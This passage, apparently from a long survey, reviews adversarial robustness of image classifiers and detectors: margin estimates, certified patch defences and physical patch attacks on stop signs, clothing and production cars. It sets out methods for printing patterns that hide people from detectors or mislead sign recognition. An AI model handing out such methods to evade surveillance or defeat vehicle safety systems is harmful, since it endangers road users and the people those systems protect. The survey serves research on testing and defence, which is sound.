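The distance from an image to the decision boundary is called its margin. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled images a person should label next. DeepFool Active Learning picks the images with the smallest estimated margins, because the model's predictions for them are the least certain. According to *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025), the method also adds the adversarial version of each chosen image to the training set, with the same label as the original.

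The program uses only the order of the distances, so it would choose the same images if DeepFool doubled every distance. If DeepFool overestimates some distances more than others, the program will pass over some useful images, which wastes part of the labelling effort but does not produce a false claim. The 2025 paper proposes a different estimate, the smallest budget at which an adversarial perturbation succeeds, and tests whether extra training examples from a formal verifier help more than those from the fast gradient sign method.

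Other researchers explicitly use attack distances as upper bounds, which are valid however large the attack's error. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) does this to study where a network's decision boundary lies. It reports that the fast gradient sign method worked much less well at points far from the training data, because the gradients there were vanishingly small. At such points, an upper bound can be valid but too loose to be useful.

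### Comparing groups of people

*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) proposes that a fair classifier should be equally robust for different groups. If one group's images lie closer to the boundary on average, small disturbances will cause more errors for that group even when accuracy on unaltered images is equal. The paper calls this robustness bias and estimates it with adversarial attacks and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. It found this bias in many leading models on common datasets.

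Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, covers the same line of work. He treats DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack as upper bounds on the distance and randomised smoothing as a lower bound. He reports that, across many models, people in some groups, such as Black people, may be easier to attack.

A comparison between groups of people is valid only if the attack's error is about the same for both. Suppose the true average distance is 0.10 for each of two groups, but DeepFool overestimates it by a factor of 1.8 for one and 2.9 for the other. The measured distances would be 0.18 and 0.29, and the second group would appear much more robust. These factors come from tests on whole networks, and it is an open question how much the error varies between groups of people.

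Dooley's work includes an exact calculation for multinomial logistic regression. DeepFool's formula is exact for that model because its scores are linear, so the calculation is weak evidence of DeepFool's accuracy on deep networks. Agreement between DeepFool and a stronger attack is better evidence, as is agreement with the lower bound from randomised smoothing, although that bound strictly applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

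Researchers also use average distances to study how fairness and robustness affect each other. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that reducing bias can bring training images closer to the decision boundary. It also reports that adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between classes. Such studies need a strong attack, because a change in training can also change how much the attack overestimates the distance.

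### Uses that depend on the length

DeepFool's error matters most when its distance is used to measure robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), a study of retina-inspired vision, uses DeepFool to measure what it calls worst-case robustness. It compares adversarial training with defences that transform the image, such as JPEG compression. For the transformations, DeepFool starts from the clean image as usual, but the program checks whether the attack has succeeded using the model's output on the transformed image.

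Compression may remove part of the perturbation, so DeepFool has to keep iterating until enough of it survives. An attack that took the compression into account might succeed with a much smaller change. DeepFool misranked even two adversarially trained networks that used no compression, so the ranking should be checked with a stronger attack.

*Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) uses DeepFool with a fixed budget ε, which is even more fragile. If DeepFool's perturbation is longer than ε, the program shrinks it to length ε and tests the result. Suppose a perturbation of 0.09 would fool the model, but DeepFool finds one of 0.26 in a poor direction. With a budget of 0.20, the program shrinks it by 23%. On the ResNet-18, most of DeepFool's perturbations stopped working after much less shrinking than that, so the shortened perturbation would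 probably fail. The evaluator would then count the image as robust, even though a perturbation less than half the size of the budget would fool the model.

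## Defences against patches and how they are tested, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training at 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most 0.031, but a patch can make larger changes. In a simplified example with one pixel value, suppose the correct class's lead stays at 1 for changes up to 0.031, then falls by 4 per unit of further change. No attack at 8/255 can succeed, but a change of 0.5 reduces the lead to about −0.88, so the classifier chooses the wrong class.

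The design of ordinary networks makes the problem worse. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet-50, which computes a grid of local features and averages their class scores. Each feature's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is 483 pixels wide. This is wider than the usual ImageNet input, so even a small patch can influence most features. A patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of features that favoured a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. The network misclassified 99.9% of images, partly because the patch produced a few extremely high scores that dominated the average. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its receptive fields or averaging step.

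### Finding the patch and blanking it out

The earliest defences tried to locate the patch and remove it before classification. Digital watermarking, from 2018, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and masks regions where many of these gradients are large. Local gradient smoothing, from 2019, detects sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which are common in adversarial patches, and darkens those pixels. *Jujutsu* (2021) lists several related methods, including one that masks the most influential features and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

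In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) first tested both defences with a standard iterative gradient attack and reproduced most of their reported robustness. They then attacked each defence and its classifier together. For digital watermarking, they computed gradients as if the masking step returned its input unchanged, the same shortcut used to break PixelDefend. For local gradient smoothing, they differentiated through the smoothing itself. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

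| Patch size | Smoothing, standard attack | Smoothing, adaptive attack | Watermarking, standard attack | Watermarking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 (2% of the image) | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, so an attacker who could place them anywhere might do even better. The paper that introduced local gradient smoothing had also reported that the defence resisted attacks that use approximate gradients.

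Another weakness of digital watermarking was its low accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, this was 45.3%, compared with 59.3% under the standard attack with a 5 by 5 patch. The defence always removes something, so if there is no patch, it deletes part of the object.

### The first certificate

Chiang and colleagues then built a defence that comes with a proof. For a given patch location, each pixel value under the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and the rest are known. Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest output of each unit in the first layer, then uses these ranges to calculate those of the next layer, and so on up to the logits. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies under the patch and b is 0.5, its output is between −0.5 and 1.5.

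If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, no patch at that location can change the classifier's prediction. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every location, or 28 × 28 = 784 times for a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. Two units that always output the same value differ by 0, but a method that tracks only each unit's range, say 0 to 1, has to allow for a difference of up to 1. Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduced their accuracy. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 47.8% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 30.3% against 5 by 5 patches. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

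### Voting over small pieces

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, gave a simpler way to prove that a classifier resists patches. Their method runs a classifier on many small pieces of the image, each with everything else blanked out, and picks the class with the most votes. A patch can change only the votes from pieces it touches.

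Suppose there are 100 pieces and a patch can touch at most 10 of them. On the unaltered image, "cat" gets 60 votes, "dog" 38 and other classes 2. The worst possible patch turns 10 votes for "cat" into votes for "dog", and "cat" still wins by 50 to 48. Each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two, so a lead of more than 20 is safe whatever the patch looks like. If the original vote were 58 to 40, 10 changed votes could give "dog" a win by 50 to 48. A lead of exactly 20 can end in a tie, which the defence settles by a fixed order of the classes.

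Vertical bands of the image worked best. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of the possible bands of width s. With 5-pixel patches and 4-pixel bands on CIFAR-10, that is 8 of 32 bands, so a class that leads by more than 16 votes can't be overtaken. This defence certified 57.6% of test images and classified 83.8% correctly without an attack, far better than interval bound propagation.

The method is a "derandomised" version of an older one in which each vote used a random set of scattered pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so the older method could only sample them and estimate the result. With 32 bands, Levine and Feizi count every vote, so the certificate is exact. Bands also overlap the patch less often than scattered pixels do. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time,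 compared with 25% for a 2 by 2 block.

A narrow band often contains too little of the object for the classifier to identify it. On ImageNet, the defence classified only 44.6% of unaltered images correctly and certified 13.9% against 42 by 42 pixel patches.

### Small receptive fields

PatchGuard can use BagNet, a convolutional network in which each local feature depends on a region of only 17 by 17 pixels. One pass through the network gives class scores for all these regions, so PatchGuard doesn't have to run the classifier separately on each one. If neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most a 6 by 6 window of them.

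Limiting the number of affected features is not enough when a defence adds up scores instead of fixed-weight votes, because a single score can be arbitrarily large. For each class, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, finds the window with the highest total for that class, deletes it and adds up the remaining scores.

Suppose "cat" scores 30 in total on the unaltered image, including 5 from the window the patch will affect, and "dog" scores 12 outside that window. If the patch adds 1,000 to "dog", the defence deletes the affected window and leaves 12. If a subtler patch adds so little that the defence deletes a different window, "dog" still ends with 12 or less, because the defence deletes the highest-scoring window and so removes at least as much as the affected window contains.

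The patch can also reduce the "cat" score in its window to zero, leaving 25. The defence then deletes the highest remaining window for "cat". If that window contributes 8, "cat" still has 17, more than the 12 for "dog". The defence certifies an image if the correct class still scores higher than every other class in this worst case, at every patch location.

On ImageNet, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of unaltered images correctly and certified 26.0% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. An ordinary network is much more accurate on unaltered images because its features can combine information from the whole picture.

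### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and passes the rest to any classifier, instead of relying on small pieces of the image. The masks are placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 image, a grid of 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels is enough.

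The algorithm has three steps:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every possible second mask. If all the answers with the second mask agree with the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, return the majority answer from the first step.

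Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat". The classifier still answers "cat" under most single masks, but it answers "dog" under the mask that hides the patch. It still answers "dog" wherever a second mask is added to that image, so the defence returns "dog". If another first mask leaves the patch visible and gives "fox", one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore "dog", and the defence rejects "fox" because the answers disagree.

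To certify an image, an evaluator checks that the classifier gives the correct answer on the unaltered image under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, counting each mask paired with itself. If all 666 answers are correct, the defence cannot return a wrong answer at any step:

- In step 1, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer, so the 36 answers cannot all agree on a wrong one.
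- In step 2, some second mask always hides the patch and gives the correct answer, so a wrong minority answer cannot pass.
- The defence reaches step 3 only if no minority answer passed. If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would have given a minority answer, and that answer would have passed.

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. It certified 62.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. The defence took about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

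### What a certificate covers

A certificate of this kind holds for any pattern and any location, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. Nobody has to design an adaptive attack to check it. But it holds only for the size, shape and number of patches that the proof assumes.

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell from 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels to 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image. The designer has to choose masks for a particular patch size in advance. Overestimating that size lowers certified accuracy gradually, but the guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than the designer assumed.

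A strip one pixel high and 224 pixels long covers only 0.4% of the image but is too long for a 64 by 64 mask to hide. PatchCleanser can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image if it uses masks of six different shapes. On 500 test images, its certified accuracy was 49.8% for these rectangles, compared with 68.2% for squares.

Defending against two patches requires trying every pair of masks in the first step and checking every set of four for the certificate. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

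None of these proofs covers faint changes outside the patch. Levine and Feizi found that their defence was somewhat less accurate under an ℓ∞ attack than an undefended network.

Certified accuracy is also measured over a set of labelled test images without patches. It does not tell a user whether the answer for a particular camera image is safe, because that image may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser's check cannot certify an image whose patch has fooled the undefended classifier. When a mask hides the patch, the classifier gives its original answer, which differs from its answer on the patched image, so the answers cannot all agree.

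Zhou and colleagues' own defence, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once and certifies some of these images. They attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the image. MRCert restored and certified the correct answer for 35.1% of the patched images that fooled the classifier. The proof assumes that the camera image has at most one patch.

A weaker guarantee can be easier to obtain. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method that certifies that the correct class stays among a classifier's top few predictions, which may be enough if a person makes the final choice. With patches 96 pixels wide, the method still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples in tests.

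### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The results below are for a square patch covering about 2% of the image. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, which Zhou and colleagues ran for comparison with their own defence.

| Defence | Year | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
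| PatchCleanser | 2021 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 2024 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask | 2025 | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert | 2026 | 81.3% | 39.5% |

MRCert's figure is lower because its certificates can also apply to patched images. Defences that vote over pieces of an image have improved too, with vision transformers as their classifiers. They now certify about 41% of images and have 71% accuracy when there is no attack.

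The highest figure, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), should be treated with caution. The defence uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them hide any given patch, with k set to 6 in the ImageNet test. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

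This rule can fail. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the correct answer, "dog", and one further mask, which hides nearly all of the patch, also gives "dog", so that "dog" appears seven times. If all the other masks give "cat", no class appears exactly six times, and the defence returns "cat". The theorems in *CertMask* prove how many masks cover each patch, but they do not rule out this case.

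A single round of masks is enough to detect a patch. Minority Reports, a defence that only detects patches, had a certified detection rate of 74.3% in the PatchCleanser experiments, close to CertMask's 75.5%. Recovering the correct answer is harder, and PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the highest figure in the table that has a complete proof.

CertMask's masks are also smaller, 48 pixels wide instead of 64, so they hide less of the object. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, this setting needs 1,176 masked copies of each image. PatchCleanser needs only 36 when its first-round predictions all agree.

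Results on ImageNet do not always hold for other kinds of image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser, used with two ordinary networks, certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images against patches covering 2.4% of the image. The networks misclassified many of the masked signs. Training them on masked images raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy without an attack by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The tests used 2,000 images and one training run per setting, but gains of more than 50 points are too large to be due to chance.

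### ImageNet-Patch

An evaluator has to attack a model that has no certificate, and optimising a new patch for every model is slow. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made patches in *ImageNet-Patch*. Each is 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and is designed to make a classifier predict one target class, such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar". They optimised the patches against AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet simultaneously, under random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre.

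Pasting the ten patches onto the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that RobustBench uses gives 50,000 test images. The evaluator then only has to run the model on them. Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models and recorded how often each gave the correct class and how often it gave the patch's target. These are some of the results:

| Network | Training | Correct, no patch | Correct, with patch | Target class |
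|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Ordinary, used to make the patches | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | Ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | Adversarial | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | Adversarial | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |
| Best network trained on extra data | Ordinary, with far more images | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

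The patches almost never made the adversarially trained networks predict the target class, but they still lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points. Pintor and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps against patches, though less than against the perturbations it was designed for. They worry that defences have become too specialised in one kind of attack.

Part of the loss occurs because a patch this size near the centre often hides some of the object. Pintor and colleagues also pasted random patches onto the images and found that a model's accuracy with them was almost a linear function of its accuracy without a patch. The relationship was looser for the optimised patches, so those patches do more than hide the object. The table does not show how much of each network's loss comes from hiding the object alone.

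The results are better evidence that a model is weak than that it is robust. The patches exploit features that three older networks rely on, and another network may resist them only because it relies on different features. SqueezeNet, one of the three, assigned 61.0% of images to the target class, while GoogLeNet, which was not used to make the patches, did so for 9.0%. The random-search experiments on VGG-16 showed a similar gap between transferred patches and patches made on the model itself.

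Fixed patches are an even weaker test of a defence, because a filter that recognised only these ten patterns would score well without stopping any other patch. Pintor and colleagues describe their test as a quick first check and suggest using the patches as starting points for an attack optimised on the model itself.

### What a common patch test would have to settle

Pintor and colleagues also proposed adding their patches to RobustBench. A patch counterpart to AutoAttack is harder to design because a norm and a budget don't fully define the threat.

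An evaluator also has to choose the patch's shape, where it may go, how far it may rotate or shrink, and whether one pattern must work on every image. Pintor and colleagues compared eleven earlier patch attacks and found that they differed on most of these points. Some allowed for changes of location, size and angle, and others for none. A model's accuracy under a patch optimised for one image and one location is not directly comparable with its accuracy under a patch that must work anywhere.

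Searching over patch locations is also difficult. A 50 by 50 patch has 30,625 possible positions on a 224 by 224 image, and the best pattern may differ at each one. Testing only a few positions will overstate robustness. Teams have also adapted the same attack in different ways. Levine and Feizi modified the attack that Chiang and colleagues had used, and Zhou and colleagues then adapted Levine and Feizi's procedure.

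Papers on certified defences use more consistent test settings. Many report results for one square patch covering 1%, 2% or 3% of an ImageNet image, or 0.4% or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, with any content and at any location. They can compare certified accuracies without choosing an attack. But ordinary models have no certificate, and certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so it can make a defence look weaker than it is. A standard attack using the same square patches would add an upper bound.

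### Object detectors

The choice of attack matters just as much for detectors. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, tested common detectors on aerial photographs with four kinds of patch, optimised with full access to the detectors. The table shows which ones performed best. APPA and CBA are patch attacks designed for aerial images.

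| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | Swin Transformer | YOLOv5 | Cascade R-CNN |
| APPA, patch on the object | Cascade R-CNN | FreeAnchor | YOLOv5 |
| APPA, patch beside the object | Faster R-CNN | FreeAnchor | Cascade R-CNN |
| CBA | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |

No detector was among the top five under all four attacks. By contrast, YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 were the top two under each of seven kinds of noise and bad weather. A buyer who tested with only one of these patches could easily choose a detector that does badly against another, though rankings can exaggerate small differences.

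Certificates are also harder to define for detectors. Double masking compares one label per masked image, while a detector's boxes shift slightly with every mask, so the designer must first decide how far a box may move and still count as the same detection. A 64 by 64 mask can also cover a distant pedestrian completely, leaving the detector no pixels of that person even if the mask has removed the patch.

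## Patches on real objects and deployed systems, 2018 to 2026

Most of the patch results so far come from images that researchers edited on a computer. A pattern on a real object has to work while the camera moves and the light changes, and on clothing, also while the fabric folds. Researchers have photographed and filmed such patterns on road signs and people, but they have rarely tested them against commercial products.

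### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered stop signs so that a classifier would label them as speed-limit signs. They optimised the changes on photographs of real signs at different distances, angles and light levels, because computer-generated variations might miss some physical effects. One version was a poster that covered the whole sign with a faint pattern. The others were stickers on a real sign, shaped like graffiti or abstract black and white blocks.

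They first photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then filmed it from a car, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They had trained both classifiers themselves, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. The table gives the share of images that the classifier assigned to the chosen speed limit.

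| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American signs | 67% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high, but they come from small samples. A sticker that worked 82% of the time would still succeed at all 15 positions in about one test out of 20.

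The researchers also cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the classifier's input as expected. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers made the American classifier output the chosen speed limit in 70% of images and any wrong answer in 90%. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. A car's camera system also has to find the sign before it can read it, and Eykholt and colleagues later attacked that step with the detector version described above.

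### Printers, cameras and changing light

Physical attacks usually add a printability term and a smoothness term to the loss, as the eyeglass attack did. The printability score in that attack multiplies a pixel's distances to all the printable colours. Thys and colleagues, who made patches that hide people from a detector, count only the distance to the nearest printable colour:

NPS = Σ_p min_c |p − c|

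where p runs over the patch's pixels and c over the printable colours. The difference matters when there are many colours. If a pixel is 0.5 away from each of 30 printable colours, the product of the distances is about one billionth, so the penalty almost disappears although the printer cannot produce the colour. The nearest-colour version still gives 0.5.

Besides removing detail that a camera would miss, the smoothness term changes pixels that the attack would otherwise never optimise, according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a 2019 study of printed patterns. When a program shrinks a large patch to fit a small person in a training image, it skips some of the patch's pixels. The smoothness term makes these pixels more like their neighbours.

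Attackers handle lighting and camera noise by varying them at random while training the patch, an application of expectation over transformation. Thys and colleagues changed the brightness and contrast, added noise, rescaled the patch and rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way.

Another approach is to predict how colours will print. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a palette of 960 colours on a shirt, photographed it, and fitted a quadratic formula that converts each digital colour into its printed appearance. The attack then optimises the pattern as it will appear on camera, and needs no printability penalty.

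### From a cardboard sign to a T-shirt

Thys and colleagues printed their patch on a board about 40 centimetres square, which a person held in front of the body. The detection rates given earlier for their patches all come from digitally edited photographs. For the board, they report only that it worked "quite well" on video and that holding it in the right position mattered, without saying how many trials they ran. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, adds that the patch transferred poorly to other detectors and that the study did not address distance.

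A board stays flat, but a shirt wrinkles whenever its wearer moves. To measure this, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. They located the corners of the squares in each frame and used a thin plate spline to work out how the fabric between the corners had moved. The formula for a point's horizontal displacement is

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

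where φ and ψ are the coordinates of the point p, and p̂ᵢ are the corners. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical displacement. The first three terms describe shifting, stretching and slanting. The sum adds local bending around each corner, which represents the wrinkles. The attack applied deformations measured this way to the pattern during training.

The researchers then filmed 24 new videos of people wearing the finished shirts. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but still found people in ordinary clothes. For comparison, they printed a shirt with a pattern made without the wrinkle model and another with a patch made by Thys and colleagues' method.

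| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| With the wrinkle model | 57% | 47% |
| Without the wrinkle model | 37% | 26% |
| Thys and colleagues' method | 18% | 14% |

The success rate against YOLOv2 was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. It was 63% when the wearer ran in place but only 32% when the wearer sat, because sitting hides part of the pattern. The shirt worked well up to 4 metres from the camera and within 20 degrees of facing it. The success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

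The shirt patterns also transferred poorly between the two detectors. In digital tests, a pattern made for one fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports a larger set of photographs: 630 of people with or without printed posters, taken at 15 locations, and 360 of a person with or without patterned shirts, taken at ten. One control was the best poster held upside down. It worked poorly, so the detector was responding to the specific pattern, not just to a busy texture covering the body.

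The posters were less effective than the same patches pasted in digitally. To find out why, the researchers printed photographs of people, laid small paper patches on them and photographed the result. The patches on these "paper dolls" had no folds and the viewpoint hardly changed, yet they did only slightly better than the posters. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to the camera's limited resolution, image processing and compression.

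In that study, simulating crumpled fabric during training made the posters less effective, apparently because it made the optimisation harder. This does not contradict the T-shirt result, because posters don't crumple and the simulated wrinkles were random, whereas Xu and colleagues had measured theirs on a moving person.

### Whole garments and the definition of a miss

A camera to the side of a person captures only a distorted piece of a patch on their chest. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) therefore covers the whole garment with an expandable pattern, so that part of it is visible from any direction. The earlier *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) models the curves and wrinkles of clothing and reports success rates of up to 100% for people standing still and up to 77% for people moving.

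*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) tested full outfits that look like ordinary camouflage. Three actors wore them in front of a camera connected to Faster R-CNN. An outfit designed with simulated fabric deformations hid its wearer 85.94% of the time, compared with 19.27% for one designed without them. Random camouflage hid its wearer 0% of the time, so camouflage alone did not confuse the detector.

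The same work shows how much a success rate can depend on the scoring rule. Evaluators usually count a person as detected if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover, and the required minimum is often 0.5. If the detector draws a box that contains the true box but has three times its area, the overlap is only 0.33. The attack then counts as a success, although a guard watching the screen would see that the system had found someone.

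In digital tests, the 2022 texture had a success rate of 99.98% when the required overlap was 0.5, but 21.73% when it was 0.1. The camouflage stayed above 99% at both thresholds. Much of the older texture's apparent success therefore came from distorting the boxes rather than removing them.

Recent designs simulate more of the scene. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles and optimises it on a rendered person while varying the viewpoint, distance, background, light and weather. Wang, Long and colleagues report an average success rate of 86.2% across detectors. They also made clothing with the camouflage and tested it at several distances and angles.

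### How success changes across a scene

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measures a patch's success as a function of the camera's position, which shows where the patch works in a way that a single success rate cannot. The program reconstructs a real place from many photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. It then attaches a fixed patch to an object in the reconstruction and renders the scene from thousands of positions.

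To check the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each scene. They then rendered the same views and compared how often the patch made a vision transformer choose the target class in the renders and in the photographs. They also tested the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it onto the image.

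| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m, 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
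| Over 3 m, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Tests with the pasted patch are least accurate for close views from the side, where they predict a success rate of about 60% but the real patch almost never worked. AdvScene is much more accurate for these views.

AdvScene's result over all photographs is close, 46.0% against 45.3%, partly because errors in different rows cancel. Its average error across the eight rows is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 19 for the pasted patch. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimates success by 15 to 17 points and does worse than the pasted patch. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on its results for shorter distances. This limits what can be learned from it about road signs, which drivers usually see from further away.

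They then rendered patches in 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. The patches usually worked most often near the viewpoint they had been optimised for, and less often as the camera moved away. Larger patches worked more often but still failed from unfavourable angles.

Yuan and Zhang compared the usual additions to physical attacks on rendered scenes. Only random geometric changes during training, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, greatly widened the range of positions from which a patch worked. Training with blur, noise and compression alone achieved almost nothing, the printability term made little difference, and the smoothness term helped only slightly. Because no printer alters the colours in a rendered scene, these results don't establish whether a printability term helps a printed patch.

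### Patches that respond to a trigger

An ordinary patch affects every camera that has it in view. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed patch that is meant to leave a model's answer unchanged until a visible trigger appears. The trigger can be coloured light on the patch or a nearby object, such as a traffic cone. In one example, a detector identifies a patched stop sign correctly in normal conditions, misses it under green light and labels it "no passing" when a cone stands beside it.

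This is possible because a network's prediction for one part of an image can depend on the rest of the image. Let g be the gradient of the loss for the correct answer when the trigger is absent, and g_c the gradient when it is present. The patch adds a perturbation in the direction g_c − g. If the two gradients are at least 90 degrees apart, this perturbation raises the loss only when the trigger is present.

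For example, if g = (1, 0) and g_c = (−1, 2), the direction is (−2, 2). A small step of α(−2, 2) raises the loss by 6α with the trigger and lowers it by 2α without it. Jiang and colleagues prove that such a perturbation exists if g_c is also long enough. The argument treats the loss as linear, so it is only approximate for a large change such as a patch. They also report that effective patterns become harder to find with each additional trigger.

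The SwitchPatch evaluation covers three object detectors, five traffic-sign classifiers, three models that label every pixel, and four that estimate depth, along with physical trials on a small unmanned ground vehicle. In depth estimation, the aim is to make an obstacle appear nearer or farther than it is. SwitchPatch requires neither the special equipment nor the camera details that an attacker needed for TPatch, an earlier design that used sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser.

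A patch of this kind weakens any safety test that photographs suspicious objects only under normal conditions. It also has to meet a stricter standard than an ordinary patch, responding to the intended light but not to street lamps or sunsets.

In trials on moving machines, evaluators also need to measure an attack's success by counting failed tasks rather than altered outputs. If a patch changes one movement that a robot's model predicts, the model may correct the error when it processes the next camera frame. The same applies to a model that reads images and text when a robot acts on its answers.

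### Traffic signs and production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the computer-security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The cars recognise signs with a camera and show them to the driver. The attacks used stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25-mile-per-hour speed-limit sign, and succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

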